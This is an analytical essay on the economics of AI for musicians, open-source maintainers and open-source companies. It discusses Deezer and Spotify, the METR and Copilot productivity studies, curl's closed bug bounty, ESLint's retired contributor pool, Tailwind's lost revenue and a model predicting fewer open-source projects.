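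These figures may undercount AI tracks, because Deezer acknowledges that its tool recognises only the output of certain generators. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces listening. Its head of research told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the AI music was essentially spam, but some AI-generated bands have had millions of plays on Spotify without listeners being told how the music was made. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* describes a survey in which 97% of people couldn't identify which songs were AI-generated in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. The low quality of much AI music may therefore not protect human musicians for long.

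### Who gains from AI music

The most obvious benefit is that hobbyists can make songs they could not have made before. Most of this benefit is user surplus rather than income. About half of the people who uploaded music to Spotify in 2025 were first-time uploaders, and the payment figures suggest that very few of them will earn much.

One exception is Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi who writes lyrics and turns them into songs with Suno, a service that generates music from text. She releases them under the name Xania Monet. Luminate cites a reported $3 million advance for the act in September 2025, and one of the songs reached the top 30 of an American radio chart. Waldfogel's account of unpredictable hits fits this case, since few labels would have paid for a studio album by an unknown poet who did not sing. Rosen's account fits it too, because one act reportedly received millions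 while tens of thousands of AI tracks a day went almost unheard.

Professional musicians can use AI to write demos or replace hired players, but recording was already cheap, which limits the savings. Getting heard is harder, and the platforms own the complementary asset, access to listeners. Spotify's Discovery Mode, for example, gives a track a better chance of being recommended if the artist or label accepts a lower royalty rate on the resulting plays, so the musician in effect pays for that access. A band with loyal fans depends less on such offers and can also sell concert tickets, which an anonymous AI act can't easily do. Listeners' attitudes may also help human musicians, since 45% of those Luminate surveyed were uncomfortable with the use of AI to compose original music.

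AI music increases streaming platforms' storage needs and exposure to fraud without adding subscribers, although Deezer now also earns revenue by licensing its detection tool to other companies. A platform would gain much more if listeners came to accept AI music that it could obtain for lower royalties than it pays now.

The major labels are trying to secure a share of AI income through licences. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024 over the use of their recordings to train AI models. In October 2025 Universal settled with Udio and agreed to license its music for a new subscription service, and in November Warner made agreements with both Udio and Suno. All three majors also licensed their music to a smaller company, Klay. Warner said its artists could decide whether to let Suno's users generate music with their voices, names and compositions. The companies kept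 the financial terms private, so outsiders can't tell how much will reach musicians. Artists whose contracts give them a small part of streaming royalties may also get only a small part of AI income.

Independent musicians have a weaker position, even though independent artists and labels generate about half of Spotify's royalties. Some take part in licensing deals through Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels and distributors and made a deal with the AI company ElevenLabs in 2025. Musicians who release their own songs have no label to bargain for them, so they will share in licence fees only if their distributor gets a deal and passes the money on, or if they win a copyright claim of their own.

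## Open-source maintainers: faster coding and more to review

Unlike musicians, who receive more royalties when their songs get more plays, most open-source maintainers receive nothing when more people use their software, because the licence lets anyone copy it. Users already get nearly all of the value. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that firms would spend about 3.5 times as much on software if open-source code did not exist. An AI tool is therefore unlikely to raise a maintainer's income directly. It could save time, which the maintainer could use to write more code or to stop work earlier.

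Maintainers also spend much of their time on other people's code. On GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects, an outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer reads it, may ask for corrections, and merges it into the project or closes it. Users can open issues to report faults or ask for features. AI speeds up the maintainer's own coding, but it also speeds up everyone else's, which gives maintainers more pull requests to read. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that by February 2026 between 22% and 29% of projects in a large sample used coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little step-by-step direction.

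### Does AI save maintainers time?

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks in projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but the mistaken belief still matters because much of the evidence about maintainers' time comes from surveys.

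The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Half of them had at least ten years' experience. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
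| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these results alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR calls the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI could help most.

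METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

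The refusals are a sign that developers value the tools. People turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing, and one compared coding by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, since they may just find the work more pleasant, which would also be a gain for a volunteer.

Both trials timed tasks that the developers had chosen. They did not measure the reviewing that other people's AI tools created for them.

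### Two studies of GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used AI coding tools, suggests code as a programmer types. When GitHub began charging for it in June 2022, it gave free access to maintainers of the most popular projects, which it chose using a secret ranking. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares maintainers just inside the cutoff with those just outside it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from their free access to Copilot.

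Among maintainers with free access, coding's share of GitHub activity rose by 5.4 percentage points from about 44%. The share of project management, which includes reviewing pull requests and dealing with issues, fell by ten points from about 40%. Maintainers reviewed fewer pull requests and worked in projects with far fewer other people. They also tried more new projects and programming languages. The languages they tried were associated with slightly higher pay, about $1,700 a year on average, but the study did not measure whether anyone's income rose.

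The drop in project management looks too large. Only about 16% of the maintainers with free access used Copilot at all in the first year. For the average across all of them to fall by ten points, those who used it would have had to cut their project management by about 60 points, and they had only about 40 to begin with. Other methods, such as comparing matched developers, gave the same direction, which is more believable than the size. (GitHub helped to pay for the study, and two of its five authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.)

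Xu and colleagues studied an earlier test version of Copilot, which from June 2021 officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They followed 2,755 Microsoft-owned projects and 1,699 contributors for a year before and a year after that date, and compared the supported languages with others such as Java and C++. Contributors who had been least active made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests also needed slightly more correction before maintainers could merge them. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, so anything else that affected the supported languages differently from the others in those years would distort the results.

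Hoffmann and colleagues find that maintainers code more and review less, while Xu and colleagues find the opposite. Both can be right because they make different comparisons. Hoffmann and colleagues compare maintainers with and without free access to Copilot at the same moment. Outsiders' AI-assisted pull requests reach both groups equally, so the comparison isolates the effect of a maintainer's own access. Xu and colleagues compare whole groups of projects before and after Copilot arrived, so their results also include the effect of everyone else having it. Hoffmann and colleagues also count activity in all public projects, so a maintainer who leaves a crowded project to start a small one is counted as coding more.

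Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week, and spends four reviewing 16 pull requests and six writing code. An AI tool cuts coding time by a quarter, so the same code now takes four and a half hours. If the number of pull requests stays at 16, the maintainer saves an hour and a half. Six more pull requests, at 15 minutes each, would use up that time. If the number rises to 24, reviewing takes six hours, and the maintainer writes 11% less code than before in the four hours left. Without the tool, they would write 33% less. The tool helps the maintainer in either case, but with 24 pull requests they are worse off than when nobody had it.

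### How much more there is to review

Maintainers call low-quality AI-generated contributions "slop". In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of slop to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops working. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects and used the pattern from 2023 and 2024 to forecast what 2025 would have looked like without a surge in AI-assisted contributions.

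Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, which is about 520 more a week in total and fewer than two per project. Some had far larger increases. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. Maintainers also merged a smaller proportion of the pull requests they received. For one-time contributors, who had sent a project only one pull request or issue, the proportion was 18% below forecast, falling from about half to about 40%.

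One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, although complaints about slop often concern strangers who send one careless contribution and disappear. Nearly all the rest came from people who contributed more than once, a group that would include someone who sent three bad pull requests.

The study did not identify which pull requests involved AI and had no comparison group, so its estimates of AI's effect include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The estimates are also not fully consistent, because the proportion of pull requests merged fell by 3.5% for returning contributors and 18% for one-time contributors, but by only 1% overall. This is probably because the researchers made a separate forecast for each group. The results for issues are even less reliable, since the method also found an effect when the researchers used a false start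 date of January 2024 for the surge. The rise in pull requests passed the same test.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted only the pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. It found 1,786 in 10,000 popular projects. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for about 42% of the total. But the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers typically closed these pull requests within three days and merged very few. Only 14% included a disclosure that the contributor had used AI.

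A survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports many large open-source projects, produced a much higher figure. In *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, and 31% in large projects. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% is an average of guesses by 111 people, whom the foundation and its partners recruited through their own newsletters and social media. Raskin and colleagues' count must be too low, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. The survey figure may well be too high, because people who are tired of slop have more reason to answer a survey about AI. Neither source gives a reliable average, but the count shows that the problem was growing quickly in 2026.

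Good contributions take time to review as well. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 projects from January 2023 to May 2026 and compared those that had adopted coding agents with those that had not yet adopted them. The number of human contributors did not change significantly, but review depth, a measure of how much reviewing each contribution gets, rose by 5.3%. Newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points, starting as soon as a project adopted agents.

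The fall in newcomers' share seems to conflict with the Linux Foundation survey, in which 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. AI may make it easier to make a first contribution but harder to become a regular member of a project, if agents now do the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on. Projects find their maintainers among newcomers, so a lasting fall would leave fewer people to share the reviewing later.

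AI can review code too, but people still do much of the reviewing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) analyses 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two fast-growing projects for running AI models. The number of comments per pull request rose considerably, and people wrote 80% to 85% of the additional comments. The study is descriptive, so it does not show that AI caused the increase.

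Studies agree less on whether AI-assisted code creates more work after maintainers merge it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that projects became harder to maintain after adopting coding agents, and that only those with no earlier AI tool had a lasting gain in speed. But *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) looked at 151 projects that openly used generative AI and found no general increase in how much code developers had to change again.

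### Maintainers who gain

Many maintainers say AI helps them. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey estimated that it cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average. According to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), they also reported that it cut reviewing time by more than 40%, and three in four maintainers used AI to help check contributions, for example by summarising a change or looking for errors in its logic. About one in five said AI made the most complex tasks slower. METR's first trial is a reason to treat these estimates with caution, but today's tools are much better, and it would be surprising if everyone who reported a large saving were wrong.

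Small projects seem to gain the most. Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that people working alone or in small teams often benefit immediately, while the pressure grows in large, well-known projects. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer, and burnout was their most common concern. If the maintainer in the earlier example had no pull requests to review, ten hours of coding would take seven and a half, and none of the time saved would go to reviewing other people's AI-assisted contributions.

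Popularity mostly brings maintainers more pull requests, unless they have something to sell to their users. Even then, sales can fall if users ask an AI instead of visiting the project's website. Some AI companies offer maintainers free subscriptions, which save them money but don't reduce the number of pull requests.

### curl and its bug bounty

The data-transfer program curl is part of much other software, so a security flaw in it can affect many people. For six years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found such flaws and reported them privately. Someone on the project had to investigate each report, since ignoring a real one could be dangerous.

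AI made it easy to write a report that looked convincing. According to Afroz and colleagues, the proportion of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If checking a report takes an hour, finding each real flaw went from taking about six hours to taking 20 to 30. The project closed the bounty in January 2026.

The reward had made even very poor reports worth sending. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and one in 25 is valid. The average report then earns its sender $20, which is too little for two days of careful research but plenty for five minutes with a chatbot. The sender risks nothing, while the maintainers have to check every report. A small fee for each report, refunded if the flaw turned out to be real, would have discouraged poor reports, but it would also have put off some honest researchers.

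The reports soon improved. Zorz reports that by April 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was instead getting more and more very good ones, almost all from people using AI. Ending the rewards probably drove away people who were only after the money, but that would not by itself make the remaining reports better. Better AI models and more skilled users probably helped too. The timing does not show which mattered more.

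Accurate reports make curl safer for everyone who uses it. They also take more work to handle than false ones, because maintainers have to fix the flaw and usually publish a new release instead of just replying. The people who now send good reports no longer receive a bounty for them.

### ESLint and the contributor pool

ESLint checks programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, for likely mistakes. Unlike most open-source projects, it had money to share. In 2022 it began paying outsiders for useful contributions, such as writing code, improving the documentation or answering other users' questions, because its leaders thought it unfair to pay team members for their pull requests and give outsiders nothing. The money came from a contributor pool of $1,000 a month, later changed to 10% of the project's monthly income.

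*Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), by ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, reports that the project's pool paid contributors $7,900 in 2022, $4,500 in 2023, $14,100 in 2024 and $24,680 in 2025, a total of $51,180. Few first-time contributors had heard of the pool before it paid them, but it encouraged some to come back, and several eventually joined the team.

In 2025 ESLint started to receive more AI-generated pull requests. It was willing to merge them but decided not to pay for them, because the money was meant to reward people who had taken the time to learn how ESLint worked. Its *AI Usage Policy* allows AI-assisted contributions if people disclose and test them, but rules out payment for anything created primarily by AI. It also limits AI-generated pull requests to issues the team has already accepted, so maintainers don't have to review changes nobody asked for.

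The payment rule depended on honesty, but only some contributors disclosed their use of AI. The team tried to detect undisclosed use by examining pull requests more closely, but this became harder as AI models improved. Other people then started accusing contributors in public comments, searching the monthly payment reports for suspicious names and sending Zakas private warnings about particular accounts. ESLint closed the pool on 13 November 2026, by which time most of the pull requests the project received were AI-generated.

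Zakas says the growing cost was not the reason. ESLint still had money and wanted to give it to people, but it could no longer tell whose work it was paying for. If it had paid for every useful contribution regardless of how people made it, it would have faced curl's problem, because a reward for merged code attracts anyone who can generate a plausible pull request in a few minutes. It would also have missed the team's aim of encouraging people who might stay.

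Before AI, a good pull request was reasonable evidence that its author had spent hours on the project and understood it, so ESLint could judge the work and assume the effort. Now that AI can write the code, a good pull request is no longer reasonable evidence of either. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 67% said they would be likely to make contributors show that they understood their own submissions. A short conversation about the code, for instance, could restore some of that evidence, but it would take up a maintainer's time. Paying only known contributors would require less checking, but it would exclude the strangers for whom ESLint created the pool.

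Even in the best year, all the outside contributors together received less than a typical programmer's salary. But they have now lost that source of income, while ESLint still accepts their code and its users still benefit from it.

### Employed and independent contributors

Many people work on open-source software as part of a job. They earn no more when they work faster, but their employer pays for the extra reviewing. An independent maintainer keeps any time saved but does the extra reviewing for free.

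The preliminary conference paper *Generative AI and the division of labor in Knowledge Work* (Lefrere, Poinsignon and colleagues, 2026) compared employed developers with others before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It followed about 47,000 developers on GitHub and classified 28% as employed. Both groups kept fewer active public projects after the release, and the number fell by about 6% more for the employed developers. Their remaining projects gained slightly more stars, which users give to projects they like, and built on existing code slightly more often. There was no clear difference in activity per project.

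The researchers suggest that firms used to maintain many small public projects partly as advertising, and that AI has made this less worthwhile. If so, firms are moving their developers' time to projects that matter more to the business. Independent developers have no such strategy, which may be why they changed less. Alternatively, users may now ask an AI to write small pieces of code that they used to take from public projects, so only the better projects still attract attention.

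These results are limited evidence of who is better off, because the paper measures projects and stars, not hours or pay. Its classification is also rough. It treats developers as employed if they list an employer or have contributed to an organisation's project, so a volunteer who once corrected a mistake in a Google project would count as employed.

The Copilot studies give limited evidence on how the effects differ between paid and unpaid work. Hoffmann and colleagues found broadly similar shifts towards coding among developers who used a company email address, so a maintainer's own AI tool seems to affect paid and unpaid work in much the same way. Xu and colleagues found extra reviewing in projects owned by Microsoft, where many core contributors were probably employees who did at least some of that reviewing during paid working hours.

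Extra reviewing is a greater burden on volunteers than on paid staff. Lefrere and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most volunteers spent fewer than ten hours a week on open source. Two more hours of reviewing takes up a twentieth of a full-time employee's week but more than a fifth of such a volunteer's, and it replaces the work most volunteers enjoy. One volunteer mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to like helping beginners with their first pull requests, but now felt that "we are doing free work for robots to validate their code". An employer can hire another reviewer or give staff more time when the backlog grows. Volunteers can only give up more of their free time, close the project to outsiders or stop. Another mentor reported that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout.

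## Tailwind CSS: more users and less revenue

Some open-source projects fund themselves by selling something extra to the people who use the free code. Tailwind CSS, a framework for styling web pages, did this successfully for several years. Developers add short labels to a page to set its colours, spacing and layout instead of writing the styling rules themselves. Shopify and NASA both use it.

Tailwind Labs, the company behind the framework, sells a product now called Tailwind Plus. A developer pays $299 once for templates, more than 500 ready-made page components and all future updates. Developers discovered the product when they visited Tailwind's website to consult the documentation. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, the components brought in more than $2 million a year by 2020. By 2024 the company had eight employees and was advertising engineering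 jobs at $250,000 to $300,000 a year.

In Teece's terms, the visitors were the complementary asset. Anyone could copy the framework, but only Tailwind Labs could advertise on the pages its users kept returning to.

In November 2025 a user proposed adding a version of the documentation that AI models could read more easily. Adam Wathan, one of the company's founders, turned the proposal down on 7 January 2026, the day after the company laid off three of its four engineers. More people were using Tailwind than ever, but visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue was down by close to 80%. Developers now asked an AI tool for a web page, and the tool wrote the Tailwind code without anyone opening the website. Wathan saw the value of the proposal, but it might have reduced visits further. He said there was now "just no correlation" between making Tailwind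 easier to use and being able to pay for its development.

### Why revenue fell further than visits

Revenue fell by 80% while visits fell by 40%, so revenue per visit dropped to a third of its old level. Lost visits can explain the whole fall in revenue only if the people who stopped coming were much more likely to buy than those who still came. That is possible, since newcomers look things up more often and don't yet own the components. Wathan didn't say when revenue began to fall, so the two figures may cover different periods.

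The lifetime licence made the company more fragile. Customers paid only once, so each year's revenue depended on finding new ones, and PPC Land notes that the market had become saturated. At $299 each, $2 million is about 6,700 sales a year. If every buyer had also paid 20% of the price each year for updates, as one customer from 2022 said they would gladly do, then after five years of steady sales 33,500 customers would have been paying another $2 million a year. Most of that income would have continued for a while even if nobody new had visited the website. The licence doesn't explain why new customers stopped coming.

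Free competitors probably took some sales as well. One of them, shadcn/ui, gives away similar components built on Tailwind. AI tools can also design a page from scratch, which replaces the paid product as well as the visit to the website. If this was the main cause of the fall in revenue, more visitors would not have saved the company.

Other software companies may be losing sales in the same way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey of organisations from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build the software with coding agents. Malo, Yu and Qiu expect customers to replace small, self-contained products first, and a set of page components fits that description. But the survey did not measure how much money these purchases involved, and purchased software's share of American investment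 has risen.

Wathan blames AI for the fall in revenue, and a loss of interest in Tailwind is an unlikely cause because it has a record number of users. But nobody outside the company can separate the effects of lost visits, AI-made designs, free competitors and a saturated market. Whatever the cause, developers gained because they can now get a well-styled page without paying $299. AI companies gained too, since many of those developers pay them a monthly subscription.

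### Sponsors come to the rescue

The layoffs attracted a lot of attention, and several technology companies announced sponsorships on 8 January. In a follow-up article, PPC Land (2026) lists the web-hosting company Vercel, Google's AI Studio team and Lovable, an AI website builder whose founder said that every app built on it uses Tailwind. Sponsors pay between $500 and $5,000 a month. At the top rate, four or five sponsors would pay for one engineer at the salaries Tailwind had advertised. Before the layoffs, the company was already receiving about $1 million a year from sponsors, not quite enough to pay for four such engineers.

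Lovable reportedly had revenue of $250 million a year, so even the top rate would cost it only about 0.02% of that. AI companies have good reason to pay, because their products would suffer if nobody maintained Tailwind. But each of them can use the code whether it pays or not, so each can hope that the others will pay. Sponsors also get their logo on a website with over 10 million visitors a month. If AI keeps reducing the number of visitors, that placement will be worth less.

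By March 2026 the company's prospects had improved. According to the description of *Talking Tailwind CSS and Founder Fitness* (2026), a Startups For the Rest of Us interview with Wathan, a candid podcast episode "accidentally turned everything around". The description also mentions unexpected sponsors and a new product, ui.sh, which Wathan hopes will let him benefit from AI instead of competing with it. On this account, sponsorship rather than a recovery in sales rescued the company.

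### A model of open source under AI

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), published sixteen days after Wathan's announcement, presents an economic model in which the same thing happens to open source as a whole. Vibe coding means telling an AI agent what a program should do and letting it write the code. The agent chooses and connects open-source packages, which are pieces of reusable software, and the user may never learn which ones the program contains.

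In the model, a developer bears the cost of designing, writing and testing a package before knowing how good it will be. The result is usually ordinary and occasionally excellent. The developer then decides whether to release it, which adds the cost of documentation and maintenance. Releasing a poor package isn't worth that cost because few people will choose it. For each user of a good package, the developer receives a reward, which may be money, reputation, a job offer or consulting work. People keep starting projects until the average reward just covers the cost.

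Each user chooses a package and then uses it either directly or through an AI agent. Koren and colleagues assume that only direct users bring the developer a reward. If a share *v* of users go through AI, the average reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) times its old level.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Share of users who go through AI | 0.7 |
| *θ* | How readily users switch between direct use and AI | 3 |
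| *σ* | How readily users switch from one package to another | 1.5 |
| *γ* | How rare excellent packages are (higher means rarer) | 3 |
| *β* | Existing software's share of what goes into making new software | 1/3 |

The value of *v* is only illustrative. The other values come from related evidence, some of it distant. For example, *σ* comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected console sales.

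### Cheaper development and lost reward

AI has two opposing effects in the model. The first is that it makes packages more useful, on average by a factor of (1 − *v*)^(−1/*θ*) with these values, or 0.3^(−1/3), which is about 1.49. Developers also benefit, because they build new packages out of existing ones. Existing software makes up a third of what they need, so the cost of development falls by about 12%, to 1.49^(−1/3) of its old level.

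The other effect is a 70% fall in the reward per user. Koren and colleagues calculate that people would start as many projects as before only if the reward fell by no more than 11%. This limit is slightly below the 12% saving because a lower reward also leads developers to release fewer packages for others to build on.

Suppose a project used to cost $10,000 to develop and earned $10,000 on average, after the expense of releasing and maintaining it. AI cuts the cost to about $8,750 and the earnings to $3,000, so many people stop starting projects. The remaining developers divide the users among fewer packages, so their earnings recover, but they also have fewer packages to build on, so their costs rise. The model settles when cost and earnings both reach about $11,600, with 26% as many projects as before. Development then costs more than it did before AI, because the loss of other people's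 packages adds more to the cost than AI saves.

The model's long-run formulas give these results:

| Outcome | Calculation | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 0.3^1.125 | 26% |
| Projects released | 0.3 | 30% |
| Average quality of released projects | 0.3^0.042 | 95% |
| User welfare | 0.3^0.375 | 64% |

User welfare is the value that users get from all the available packages. AI multiplies it by 1.49, but the smaller choice of packages multiplies it by 0.45 and the lower quality by 0.95, so overall it falls to 0.64 times its original level. Quality falls because, with less competition, developers release some packages that would not have found enough users before.

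The size of the loss depends heavily on *v*. If only 30% of users went through AI, people would start 67% as many projects as before, and user welfare would be 87% of its old level.

In the model, people start new projects until no profit is left, so developers make no profit on average either before or after AI arrives. The model therefore describes how much open-source work people can afford to do, not whether a typical maintainer becomes richer or poorer. The total reward from users, however, falls by 70%.

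### When only developers use AI

Koren and colleagues also consider a case in which developers use AI to write packages but users still read the documentation and visit the websites. Open source gains because development becomes cheaper while the reward stays the same. With the same values, developers start 16% more projects, and user welfare rises by 5%. Developers release no more packages than before, because the number of users hasn't changed and additional packages would have to compete for them. But they have more projects to choose from, so the packages they release are better.

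In this case a smaller proportion of projects is good enough to release, and developers create more software that nobody else uses. The authors treat this as a short-run stage that ends when ordinary users also turn to AI. It resembles what has happened so far: Malo and colleagues find that people began creating much more public software around early 2025, and maintainers complain about the amount of poor AI-generated code. The growth in new projects is therefore not evidence against the predicted long-run fall, but it does mean that the fall has yet to appear in the data.

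### How much AI users would have to contribute

If all of the reward depends on use, the 11% limit means that people who go through AI must bring at least 84% as much reward as direct users. With 70% of users going through AI, each of them can bring up to 16% less than a direct user, because 0.7 × 16% is about 11%.

If AI users bring nothing, at least 84% of the original reward must come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or contracts with large companies. If 60% of a project's reward doesn't depend on use, AI users need to bring only 60% as much of the remainder as direct users do. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI platforms could share revenue with the packages their agents use, or that governments and foundations could provide more money.

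These thresholds keep the number of new projects at its old level, which is a stricter goal than protecting users. Under the model's equations, the reward could fall by 45% without leaving users worse off, so AI users would need to bring in only about 35% as much as direct users. In the table, 70% of developers' or users' work with packages goes through AI, and all figures are relative to the time before AI.

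| Case | Reward per user | Projects started | Projects released | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers use AI | 100% | 116% | 100% | 105% |
| AI users bring full reward | 100% | 116% | 100% | 157% |
| AI users bring 84% as much | 89% | 100% | 89% | 144% |
| AI users bring 35% as much | 55% | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| AI users bring nothing | 30% | 26% | 30% | 64% |

In the fourth row, users are as well off as before, although developers start and release barely half as many projects. Users and maintainers can therefore have quite different interests, and a policy that satisfies users may still leave many maintainers without enough reward to continue.

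Even when AI users bring nothing, the loss to users depends on the assumption that *θ* is greater than *σ*. Under this assumption, users see little difference between working with a package directly and through AI, but they lose a lot when a package that suited them disappears. The value of *θ* comes from experiments in which early AI coding tools made developers 26% to 56% more productive. In the model, AI makes working with a package about a third more productive when *θ* is 3 and 70% of users choose AI.

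Today's agents may well do better than that. If the same 70% of users chose AI because it made them about 76% more productive, *θ* would be 1.5, equal to *σ*, and users would lose nothing overall. With a larger gain, they would be better off than before. Developers would still start only 30% as many projects, so better AI would help users much more than it would help maintainers. These results support the paper's title better as a claim about the supply of open source than as a claim about harm to users.

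### Are users really disappearing from view?

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, shows how completely people can switch to asking an AI. Malo and colleagues count 986 new questions in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 monthly level. AI was not the only cause, since monthly questions peaked at 207,000 in March 2014 and had fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT appeared. Koren and colleagues cite research that compared Stack Overflow with similar websites whose users had little access to ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

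Questions about Tailwind followed the same pattern, becoming less common on Stack Overflow while its weekly downloads kept rising. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* reports that Koren's team also ran experiments with six coding models. The packages the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the kind of engagement that usually supports maintainers.

This evidence supports the idea that use and attention no longer rise together. It is weaker evidence that maintainers lose rewards. Downloads overstate the number of new users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. For a volunteer with nothing to sell, a beginner's question can be a chore, and if an AI answers it correctly, the maintainer loses some attention but saves some time.

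### Companies that don't depend on visitors

In the Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026), a survey of 225 founders and leaders of companies built on open source, 72% said AI had a net positive effect on their companies. Nearly twice as many had opened up their core product in response to AI as had closed it. If most of them had lost sales the way Tailwind did, they would be unlikely to have given away more of their code.

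Their way of selling helps explain the difference. The Linux Foundation reports that most of these companies have two or more sources of revenue and add sales to large organisations as they grow. Developers may adopt the software, but executives approve the purchase, so a bank that needs support for a database will still sign a contract even if its programmers never open the documentation. Tailwind sold a cheap product to individual developers and advertised it only in its documentation.

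In the survey, 57% of respondents named brand recognition and trust as their main competitive advantage. These are also complementary assets, and a competitor that copies the code can't quickly acquire them.

The survey is less reassuring for independent maintainers. Its respondents run companies, so it leaves out unpaid maintainers and probably most businesses that had already failed. Respondents may also have counted cheaper programming as a benefit even if their sales did not grow. Serena, which co-produced the report, invests in start-ups, and the sponsors included Amazon's cloud business and Red Hat, which sell services based on open-source software. Even among the companies surveyed, 47% said that learning to sell to large organisations was their main difficulty in growing, and a person who maintains a package in the evenings has no sales team to help with this.

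Many maintainers also receive rewards that don't depend on visitors. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by paying employees to work on it. An employer that needs a package will pay for its upkeep whether or not other users read the documentation. Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes packages differ only in quality. Some packages are used mainly as components of other software and had few direct users even before AI, so their maintainers have less to lose.

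The model's 70% loss of reward therefore reasonably describes projects like Tailwind, but it is too pessimistic for projects that companies pay people to maintain. It may also fit unpaid maintainers who work on a package to build a reputation, because an AI agent that uses the package gives them no public credit. But nobody has measured how much of their motivation depends on being noticed.

### Cheaper maintenance

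In the model, AI lowers the cost of developing a package but not the cost of releasing and maintaining it. This is probably too pessimistic, because a tool that writes code can also write documentation and fix faults. If AI halved the cost of releasing and maintaining packages, developers would release 60% as many as before instead of 30%, and user welfare would be 83% of its old level instead of 64%. If the cost fell by 70%, as much as the reward, users would be exactly as well off as they were before AI. (Koren and colleagues write that a higher cost of sharing leads people to start more projects, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

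The time savings that maintainers themselves report are closer to half than to 70%, and extra reviewing can use them up.

Records of actual work show much less use of AI. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 589,798 commits to the projects behind the most widely used packages. Only 2.93% of the commits in the year to late July 2026 included a disclosure of AI use, although the monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share must be higher, since contributors often don't disclose their use of AI. Even so, the rapid rise suggests that many maintainers had only recently started using AI for this work, and that more of them could still save time.

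### When AI writes its own version

The model also assumes that an AI agent always uses somebody's package, but an agent can write the code itself. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered 2,430 open-ended questions about which tools a project should use. The questions didn't name any tools. For example, when asked for a way to switch features on and off for some users, the agent built a small system of its own instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service for this purpose. Custom code was the most common single answer, at 12% of all choices, according to Amplifying, the research group that published the study.

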